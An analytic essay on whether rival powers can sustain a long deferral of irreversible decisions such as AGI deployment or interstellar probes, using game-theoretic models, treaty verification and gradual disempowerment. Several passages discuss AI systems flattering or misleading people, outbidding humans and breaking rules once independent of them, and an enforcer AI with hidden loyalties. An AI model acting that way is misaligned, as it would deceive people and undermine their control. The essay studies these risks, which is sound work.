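The Cold War is also an imperfect guide to a world with advanced AI. It was mainly a contest between two superpowers, and people had time, if only minutes, to doubt their machines. Several AI-equipped powers might have better warning systems and more reliable ways to communicate, or they might have less time and more enemies to watch. The first years of such a world would provide very little evidence about its yearly risk of nuclear war. Even if conditions stayed the same, it would take about 690 years without a nuclear war to rule out, by the same test, a yearly risk above one in 300.

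## Unilateral action, competition and enforceable agreements

Rivals can fail to keep a deferral even if they never go to war. If several could each take an irreversible step, all of them must refrain every year. Suppose ten governments or companies could launch self-replicating probes to other stars, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one launches is then about 1 percent a year, and the deferral has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. The table shows how these probabilities change with the number of actors, if each has the same 0.1 percent chance.

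| Actors able to take the step | Deferral lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 37% |
| 3 | 74% | 5% |
| 10 | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 22,000 | Practically zero |

Each of the ten actors would have to keep its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe below about one in 9,500 for civilization to have a nine in ten chance of lasting a century. The number of actors would also tend to grow as the technology became cheaper. If it started at ten and doubled every 20 years, the chance of lasting a century would fall from 37 percent to about one in 7,700. These figures treat the actors as independent. If the same rare crises tempted all of them at once, their dangerous years would overlap, and the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe would be lower.

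If one actor breaks an agreement to wait, the result is not necessarily an existential catastrophe, since a hasty step might turn out well. But trying to wait can be worse than deciding now if the attempt will probably fail. Suppose that deciding together now would secure 60 percent of attainable value, deciding together after a century would secure all of it, and a step taken by one impatient actor would secure 30 percent. With a 37 percent chance of completing the century, waiting would secure 56 percent on average, which is less than deciding now, even if nothing else could go wrong.

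### The unilateralist's curse

The actor who breaks the deferral need not be selfish or reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider N actors who all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of some initiative, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the initiative is really harmful and each actor has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

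P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If the harm is as large as the typical error in the estimates (one standard deviation), each actor has a 16 percent chance of mistaking it for a benefit. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50 percent with four actors and 82 percent with ten. The most optimistic actor decides for everyone, much as an auction tends to be won by the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

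With ten actors, the probability that at least one takes the step is 21 percent if it is twice as harmful and 1 percent if it is three times as harmful. The unilateralist's curse is therefore worst for steps that are moderately bad and hard to judge. Many of the choices postponed during a long reflection could fit that description, because people would postpone the ones on which thoughtful judges disagreed.

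Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position hold back enough to cancel the bias. They could pool their information, demand a higher estimate before acting, or leave the decision to the group. In the model, with five actors and a harm of one standard deviation, a binding majority vote cuts the chance of a mistaken launch from 58 percent to 3 percent. American microbiologists similarly agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. Their moratorium held, but it lasted less than a year, until the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

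Voting on whether to act helps only if the losers abide by the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project with worldwide effects. Four promise to respect a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote too but intends to go ahead whatever the result, and the goodwill of the other four can't stop it.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when every actor has a veto. If ending a deferral required unanimity among ten actors, and the benefit of ending it equaled the typical error in their estimates of that benefit, there would be an 82 percent chance that at least one of them would mistakenly block it. Well-meaning participants could produce the endless reflection that Hanson fears. A majority rule, or another threshold well short of unanimity, would protect against both mistaken unilateral action and mistaken vetoes.

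*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support so much conformity, and quotes a similar concession from the original paper. Dissidents and inventors often did good that their contemporaries would have voted down. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were so deferential that some extra boldness helped. The objection is strong for ideas and inventions that others can later reject, but much weaker for steps that nobody can reverse. In 1859, for example, the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits, thinking they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

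### Fear of coming second

Selfish actors have a further reason to move early. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan models two rivals who could each deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost I and has a probability π of getting a safe system worth V, of which the follower receives a share S. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that costs each side D. The expected payoffs are

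Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares leading with following. Each side prefers to lead when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose deployment costs 1, each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe, the chance of safety is 80 percent and the follower gets nothing. Either side would then deploy for any prize above 1.25. Yet the leader gains on balance only if the prize exceeds 26.25, and the two sides together gain only if it exceeds 51.25. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and 26.25 the suicide region. A worse catastrophe raises the top of this range but leaves the bottom unchanged, so he expects even a serious AI accident would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

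Distrust makes the problem worse, because the actors most afraid of catastrophe can be the ones who hurry most. If each side thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, then in this example it would deploy even a worthless system to stop the rival from going first.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so because a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as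 well try to win.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. A cap on computing power could therefore backfire in a small industry if it reduced safety work without stopping development. But a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly gives its rivals a reason to slow down too, which may leave them all better off.

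Having fewer actors helps a civilization that is trying to wait, because fewer might break the deferral and each has less reason to. But Tan's cancellation depends on comparing leading with following, which assumes that if one side holds back, the other deploys. A deferral is meant to prevent that. Tan defends the assumption as a description of a race already under way, but both sides might hold back before a race starts, or if they can stop it.

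### When waiting together is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a careful pace and an accelerated one. Cooperation becomes more stable when the countries believe the risks of acceleration exceed the advantage of being first. The game assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so it covers careful development but not a halt. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a similar game could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

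*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, includes the option of not building at all. Let W be the value of winning with a safe superintelligence, D the harm of a catastrophe, and q the chance that building leads to one. If the rival pauses, pausing is better than building whenever

q > W/(W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 percent. Above it, the race resembles a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can leave to catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to cooperate if the other will. The post replies to people such as Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that any arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable because breaking out would be too easy and too tempting.

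The stag hunt is consistent with Tan's result. If the rival builds, building is still the better reply, for the reason he gives. The two stable outcomes are that everybody waits or everybody races, and expectations determine which occurs. The next table extends the post's model to show how much suspicion there can be before a pause fails. It assumes that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, that defeat is as bad as victory is good, and that each side is equally likely to win a race.

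| Chance that building ends in catastrophe | Pausing is better if the chance of a rival cheating is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | Never better |
| 11% | 10% |
| 15% | 37% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 89% |

Rivals who both expect a 20 percent risk can tolerate considerable distrust, but at 11 percent they need to trust each other almost completely. As safety research during a deferral lowers the risk, as intended, cheating becomes more attractive, and below 10 percent each side would rather build regardless of what the other does. In Binder's main example, the best time for humanity to act was when the risk had fallen to about 1 percent, so the pause would break down while the risk was still about ten times too high. To maintain the pause until the risk reached 1 percent, the rivals would have to shrink the prize for winning to about an eleventh of its original size.

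The ratio of nine to one is also a guess. A commenter on the post pointed out that, for some people, the gain from victory might be as large as the loss from catastrophe, since the winner could use all the resources of the future or escape ageing. If the gain and loss were equal, a pause would be stable only when the risk exceeded 50 percent.

### Power that shifts without a decision

A deferral can also fail without anyone breaking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Workers have received around 60 percent of US output for over a century, and their spending largely determines what firms produce. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers who will follow orders. AI that did people's work better and more cheaply would make economies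 and governments less dependent on them in all these ways.

People could gradually lose control even if nobody planned it and every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to firms that don't. As wages shrink, people's spending has less influence on what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI companies needs its citizens less, as some oil-rich states do now, and automated police give it less reason to fear them. Countries that resist these changes fall behind their rivals. Remedies can move the problem instead of solving it. State support, for example, leaves people dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

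The change could be hard to notice from year to year. If the workers' share of output fell by 1 percent of its value annually, it would drop from 60 percent to 22 percent after one century and to 3 percent after three centuries. A civilization might then keep every rule against irreversible acts and reach a wise conclusion about its future, but people would no longer control enough to carry it out.

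In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People who expect to lose their livelihoods organize, vote and strike, and the conflict could slow or reverse AI's spread. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. But strikes work only while employers need workers, so the resistance has to succeed before people lose their leverage.

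*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises other doubts. It guesses that this kind of catastrophe is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI, and suggests that people could deal with the problems as they appear. Well-aligned AI might also govern better than people do, in which case handing over control could be a good outcome. Even if it would be, handing over control is one of the largest decisions humanity could make, and drifting into it would defeat the purpose of a long reflection. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, so that people notice the drift in time.

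*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that economic growth and property law would not be enough to protect people once they stopped being useful. AI systems could outbid people for land and energy however rich the economy became. Property and contract rights protect people only while AI systems gain more from trade than from breaking the rules, and the gain from trade disappears as AI systems stop depending on humans. Laws that still bound AI systems after that point would solve the problem, so the outcome depends on whether people can build such laws into the systems beforehand.

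### Sharing the gains

Rivals have much to gain from an agreement. Suppose two powers each have an even chance of winning a race that carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Racing is worth 45 percent of the future to each, while agreeing to split it equally instead is worth 50 percent. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 72 percent to the leader and 18 percent to the other power, so the leader would reject an equal split. But any split that gave the leader between 72 and 82 percent would leave both better off.

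Even the leading power would find an equal split acceptable if it valued the second half of the universe less than the first. A power that valued half the reachable galaxies 80 percent as much as all of them would prefer a secure half to racing for all of them. This reasoning applies to powers that want safety, wealth and room to live by their own values, but not to one whose main aim is to control how everyone else lives.

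Tan suggests a windfall clause, in which developers promise in advance to share the profits of AGI. In the example with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the loser's share would have to reach about 49 percent before the rivals would wait as long as is best for them jointly. The winner would also have to keep the promise, and courts might be unable to enforce it against a developer with superintelligence. Sharing the gains can therefore give developers a reason to sign an agreement, but the agreement would still need some other means of enforcement.

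### Checking the hardware

Training advanced AI takes large numbers of specialized chips, which inspectors can count and monitor more easily than they can judge a government's intentions. Inspection works if inspectors discover a secret project before it finishes. If a project takes three years and inspectors have an even chance of finding it each year, one project in eight finishes undetected. If better algorithms cut the time to one year, half do. The 16-chip threshold proposed by Scher and colleagues has this problem, because better algorithms let the same chips do more each year.

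Inspectors would also need to learn what the chips were doing without exposing military or commercial secrets, or governments would refuse to admit them. The parties would need to agree on a response to violations, preferably one less likely to escalate than the sabotage threatened under MAIM.

Rivals who expect a greater risk of catastrophe can accept less reliable inspections. In the stag hunt example, inspections that leave a 30 percent suspicion of cheating are good enough if both sides expect a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, but not if they expect 11 percent. Spending money to convince both sides of a real danger could therefore help a treaty as much as spending it on monitoring equipment.

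Tan warns that good monitoring can start a race as well as prevent one. While it shows that everyone is years from deployment, the leader has time to be careful. Once it shows that a rival is about to finish, the side behind may rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. He therefore recommends combining verification with shared prizes. Inspections begun early could keep competitors calm for years, but they would not by themselves sustain a deferral once somebody was ready to act.

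### AI systems that carry out a treaty

A country that expects to grow stronger cannot easily promise to honour today's bargain later. Finnveden and colleagues' work on lock-in suggests a way around this, since AI could preserve a set of instructions and carry them out for a very long time. Rivals could jointly build a system to monitor and enforce a treaty, and ensure that neither side could change it alone. If the system reliably prevented everyone else from acting, and its own chance of failure was 0.1 percent a year, it would raise the chance that a deferral among ten actors lasts a century from 37 to 90 percent.

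Both sides would need to be able to confirm that the system had the agreed aims and no hidden loyalty to one country's engineers. The system would need control over enough chips, factories or weapons to stop a violation, but not so much that it could rule its makers. Both sides would also need a way to amend its instructions together, or they would be locked into a treaty written before the reflection began.

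A treaty that postpones superintelligence poses a further difficulty, because an AI system able to outwit every government that tries to cheat might have to be nearly as capable as the AI that the treaty forbids. AI enforcement suits the postponement of space settlement much better, since a civilization might already have safe and very capable AI by then.

Giving each side its own AI negotiator would be easier than jointly building an enforcer, but might achieve less. In the discussion *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors doubts that "AGI diplomats" could reliably end an arms race between their employers. Smarter negotiators might find better bargains, or they might compete to be first to commit to extreme demands. The co-author is unsure whether collective problems become easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter. A jointly built enforcer avoids part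 of this problem because it has no employer to favour, but the negotiators would still have to agree on its instructions.

### What governments accepted in 2026

The agreements of 2026 fall far short of this. In November, ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

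Governments also agreed at a UN conference that month to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that this took 13 years of discussion and that governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. Two days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

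Some governments are now willing to warn one another about accidents, and many are willing to discuss common rules. Incident alerts could help with the stag hunt, because they give rivals shared evidence of danger. But none of these agreements requires countries to admit inspectors, limit what they build or share the proceeds, and the two countries with the most to give up have not joined even the mildest voluntary promise. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, negotiations as slow as the weapons talks would finish long after the decision they were meant to postpone.

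### What a deferral among rivals needs

Preventing any actor from proceeding alone would do more to protect the deferral than making each actor more careful. Suppose ten actors decide independently, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of being willing to launch in a given year. If any of them could launch alone, the chance of a launch would be about 1 percent a year, and the deferral would have a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. If a launch needed at least two willing actors in the same year, the annual chance would fall to about 0.0045 percent, and the deferral would have a 96 percent chance of lasting that long. Rivals could impose this requirement by placing essential equipment under joint control, so that no single government could run it. Much of the protection would be lost if a crisis made several actors willing at once, or if allies pooled their equipment.

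Joint control has to begin while few actors have the technology and all of them still think using it would be dangerous. Later, there would be more actors to persuade, and safety research might have reduced the risk enough to make cheating worthwhile. The agreement therefore has to settle early how the parties will divide the benefits, so that nobody gains much by going first when the risk falls. It also needs inspectors who can find a secret project before it is finished, and a voting rule that prevents the most eager or most reluctant party from deciding for the rest.

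People must also keep enough control over income, government and the use of force to carry out whatever they eventually decide. A treaty among states does not guarantee this, because each state might honour it while its citizens lost their influence. The longer the deferral lasts, the more it depends on politics inside each country as well as on the agreement between them.

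## Shortening or dividing the wait

A shorter deferral, or one that covered fewer decisions, would give rivals fewer chances to break it and expose civilization to fewer years of risk. A civilization could think faster, or settle some questions now and postpone the rest. It could also try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, or keep growing while it deliberates.

### Calendar time and the pace of events

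An asteroid is equally likely to arrive in any given year, however fast people think. The danger from an arms race depends more on how many new weapons and crises it produces, and a technology that speeds up thought will probably speed those up too.

Ord draws a similar distinction in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), where he considers what would happen if all progress moved ahead by a year. If humanity's end has a fixed date, as with an asteroid or the death of the Sun, people gain a year at the highest quality of life they ever reach. If progress brings the end, perhaps through a fatal invention, the end also comes a year earlier and people lose a year. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album, which brings the best songs sooner but leaves the listener with one song fewer. He does not judge which ending is more likely.

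The cumulative risk during a faster deliberation is

X = (D/k)(c + me)

The deliberation would take D years at today's speed, and k is how many times faster it becomes. The yearly risk is c from dangers that depend on calendar time and e from dangers that depend on the pace of events, and m is how many times faster events move.

Suppose AI lets people do 1,000 years of deliberation in ten, so k is 100. The table sets c at one in a million, Ord's upper limit for natural risk, and e at the rest of his 0.077 percent annual risk from non-AI dangers.

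| Pace of events during the ten years | Chance of surviving them |
|---|---|
| Today's pace | 99% |
| 10 times faster | 93% |
| 30 times faster | 79% |
| 100 times faster | 46% |

The chance of surviving 1,000 years of ordinary deliberation is also 46 percent. Speeding everything up a hundredfold would therefore barely reduce the total risk. It would remove 99 percent of the natural risk, but natural risk was only 0.1 percent over the millennium.

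The tenfold case corresponds to a century of technological progress in a decade, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a pace at least that fast is likely. The table may exaggerate the danger of such a decade, because some human-made risks, such as a false alarm from an ageing radar, depend on how many years pass rather than how much technology advances. Progress would also bring new vaccines along with new pathogens. But the table leaves out the possibility that haste could make each event more dangerous.

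People would have much less time for each decision. According to the same paper, if the century after 1925 had passed in ten years, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. It would have been like living through the century at its normal pace but being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier course.

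Shortening the wait therefore reduces the risk only if deliberation speeds up more than invention does. Governments could pause dangerous research for those ten years, or reserve much of the world's AI computing power for deliberation. Rivals would have to agree to either policy, but for a decade instead of a millennium.

### Letting AI do the thinking

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who also wrote *For A Deep Reflection*, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) for giving AI systems most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. These systems would consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response, so the handover would not lock in today's values.

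If people keep making the decisions, some steps will stay slow, because people have to read the arguments, try out new ways of living and vote. Suppose these steps take 50 of the 1,000 years and AI speeds up only the rest. The reflection then lasts almost 60 years, and the risk at today's pace of events is 4.5 percent instead of 0.8 percent. Leaving the decisions to AI would avoid this delay but would also remove from the process the people most likely to object to a mistake.

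A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* worries about long chains of reasoning that nobody checks against experience. If each step has a 1 percent chance of error, an argument with 100 steps has only a 37 percent chance of being sound. AI could produce such arguments much faster than people could test their conclusions in practice.

A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* doubts that greater intelligence, more facts and harder thinking naturally lead to the best ethical theory. Even people who only want to work out their own values might end up with something different from what they meant. Human reflection could go wrong in the same way, but its slower pace gives people more time to notice that they dislike where it is going.

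AI could also mislead people who keep the final say. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI advisers might flatter users by confirming what they already believe, and anyone could use AI to argue persuasively for false claims. In one experiment, brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. The same persuasive ability could spread false beliefs. People who know this might stop listening even to good arguments.

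AI systems could earn some trust by correctly answering questions that people can check, such as forecasts and mathematical problems. It is less clear whether that trust should extend to ethics, because a system could have an excellent record on checkable questions and still have bad values.

The acceptable risk of corruption depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Suppose that a corrupted reflection is worthless and that slow human deliberation would avoid corruption. If existential risk is 0.077 percent a year, ten years of AI deliberation would be better than 1,000 years of human deliberation, even with a 50 percent chance of corruption. If humanity had already cut existential risk to one in 100,000 a year, AI deliberation would be better only if the chance of corruption were below about 1 percent. A safe civilization should therefore be much more reluctant than an endangered one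 to delegate its deliberation to AI.

### Decisions that arrive before good advice

An AI boom could force many large decisions within a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists challenges including new biological weapons, swarms of insect-sized drones, the legal rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. If ten such decisions arrived each year and governments could settle only four, 60 would be waiting after a decade.

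Well-aligned superintelligence could take over some of this work. The paper argues that preparing now for nanotechnology, for example, has limited value because the technology will probably arrive late in the boom. But a small group might use less capable AI to seize power before superintelligence exists, and would then control the superintelligence too. Treaties can also take years to negotiate, however good the advice. In 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best AI models, so even available advice might not reach the people who needed it.

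Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, expects most future suffering to come from situations that pass a point of no return by accident, without compassionate people ever gaining control. If so, people need to prevent the worst outcomes now, even if they leave the question of which future is best to wiser descendants.

### Sorting decisions by urgency and reversibility

A civilization could divide its decisions by the following procedure.

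1. Estimate how much yearly risk an action would remove and how much it would add.
2. Find out who could undo it, how long that would take and what it would cost.
3. Separate the reversible parts from the irreversible ones, and carry out the reversible parts that lower risk.
4. Postpone each irreversible part for as long as another year of thought improves the choice by a larger proportion than the yearly risk the action would remove.
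5. Protect the options that remain open, and agree on a date or event that will prompt a new look at them.

Most pathogen monitoring should be done now. On Ord's figures, the risk from engineered pandemics is about 0.034 percent a year. If early detection, cleaner indoor air and stockpiles of protective equipment would halve that risk, postponing them for 300 years would reduce the chance of survival by about 5 percent. People can switch off a sensor that tests sewage, and an air filter gives nobody power over anyone else. Surveillance of individuals is harder to undo, so it should have an expiry date and independent oversight.

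An asteroid deflector is a harder case, because it could also serve as a weapon. Even if asteroids accounted for all of Ord's upper limit for natural risk, going without a deflector for 300 years would add only a 0.03 percent chance of existential catastrophe. Building one would make people safer only if the yearly chance of someone using it to cause such a catastrophe were below one in a million. Telescopes can find asteroids without being able to move them, so a cautious civilization would build telescopes now and wait to build the deflector until it found an object on a collision course. This plan would fail if astronomers spotted a comet too late, so engineers might prepare designs in advance without assembling a working machine.

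Probes to other stars should wait. Launching them would do little to reduce risk for thousands of years, but it could permanently settle who owns other star systems, since the first settlers might be impossible to dislodge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that sending ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99 percent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute.

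An agreement to postpone such launches is more urgent, because it will be harder to reach once somebody is ready to launch. The paper proposes a ban on sending probes out of the Solar System, at least temporarily or without widespread approval. In 2025 it predicted that governments would make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years with little change. If the new agreements don't cover these probes, the decision could be left to whoever launches first.

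If urgent, reversible measures halved all non-AI risk, they would raise the chance of surviving a 300-year reflection from 79 to 89 percent. But the procedure could fail if people misjudged which measures they could undo. Governments would have an incentive to describe any power they wanted as urgent and temporary, so an independent body should decide which measures qualify.

### Choosing which technologies come first

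Bostrom introduced the term differential technological development in 2002. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues later wrote a preprint to bring the idea to a wider research and policy audience.

The reduction in risk depends on how long people live with a danger before a defence arrives. Suppose a new weapon adds 0.1 percent existential risk a year. The cumulative risk is about 2 percent if the defence comes 20 years later, and about 0.5 percent if it comes five years later. If no defence ever arrives, the danger lasts for the whole wait.

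Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies are protective. An attacker with a vaccine might feel safe releasing the disease it prevents. Missile shields and asteroid deflectors could also help an attacker. Geoengineering could limit climate change, but it could also disrupt the Indian monsoon, which many people depend on for food. If three in ten projects backfired, each doing as much harm as a success did good, the ten together would achieve only as much as four successes.

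Opinions about which technologies reduce risk also change. In 2002 Bostrom thought superintelligence was worth promoting because it could reduce other dangers, including those of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call it protective, though he finds it increasingly plausible that people will need it to develop other protections. He recommends that independent assessors from varied backgrounds regularly review whether a technology still reduces risk.

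Even when people agree on what is protective, the market may not supply it. Nielsen observes that companies improve safety quickly when customers face obvious and immediate danger. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in their first year, rival manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when harm is delayed, hard to measure or spread across people who never bought the product. Existential risks usually have all three features, so governments would have to pay for much of the protection.

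Governments can sometimes slow a technology as well. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too readily in his 2002 paper, since an imperfect ban can still help, just as a lock helps even though a determined burglar can break it. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines used to make advanced chips, and since 2018 the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen thinks rivals might need well over a decade to catch up. That could allow time to develop a defence, but it would cover only a small part of a long reflection.

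In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen considers dangers that no other invention could counter. If somebody discovered an easy way to make a destructive self-replicating machine, for instance, the only protection might be to prevent the research that leads to it. He expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of such methods. Choosing the order of inventions would then reduce risk only if people suppressed some lines of research entirely.

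Moral and political progress could also come before technological progress. Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, suggests promoting philosophical sophistication, among other things, because fast technological development may create very powerful tools before society knows how to use them well. Ord similarly thinks the case for advancing only some kinds of progress may favour advancing moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even delaying science and technology. In the formula for faster deliberation, this would increase k without increasing m.

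### Short pauses and continued growth

A civilization could also commit to short periods of reflection and renew them when necessary. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, imagines that the country leading in AI pauses its most advanced development for a month. If its leaders need more time, they extend the pause by another month, then perhaps by several. A global convention could spend a month writing a constitution for a world with advanced AI. If it needed longer, it could adopt a temporary one for a year.

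At 0.077 percent a year, each month of waiting adds a risk of about one in 16,000 from dangers other than AI. The main benefit of renewable pauses is that people can end the wait early. In the earlier example with a risk of 0.1 percent a year and rapid early learning, deciding after 170 years secured twice as much value as waiting the full 1,000. Renewable pauses would let people stop near that date if they could tell when further learning had become too slow to justify the risk.

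MacAskill also describes how short commitments could turn into permanent rule. A world government that was secure for ten years might use them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, until nobody could remove it. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". One commenter noted that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions could produce it too. Another warned that supporters of fast AI development might oppose a one-month pause because they see it as the start of an indefinite one. The leading country could also renew such a pause only a few times alone before its rivals caught up.

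A fixed time limit would prevent endless renewal and cap the cumulative risk, as long as the yearly rate did not rise. But any group that liked the fallback arrangement would have a reason to stall until the deadline.

The reader of *For A Deep Reflection* who wanted ideas checked against experience prefers to reflect while expanding and opposes any reflection that delays expansion by much. Expanding during the reflection would avoid the dangers of stagnation and let people learn from different ways of living, but an early mistake could spread with the settlers. A safer version would allow growth only within the Solar System.

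Civilization could keep growing within the solar system during the reflection. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, people use energy equal to about 0.01 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth, which is itself only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Energy use could grow by 2 percent a year for about 1,500 years before it exceeded that output. But the first country to industrialize space could become so powerful that the rest of humanity had little say in the reflection's outcome. Humanity would therefore need early rules for sharing the solar system's resources, even if it waited centuries to decide what to do with the galaxy.
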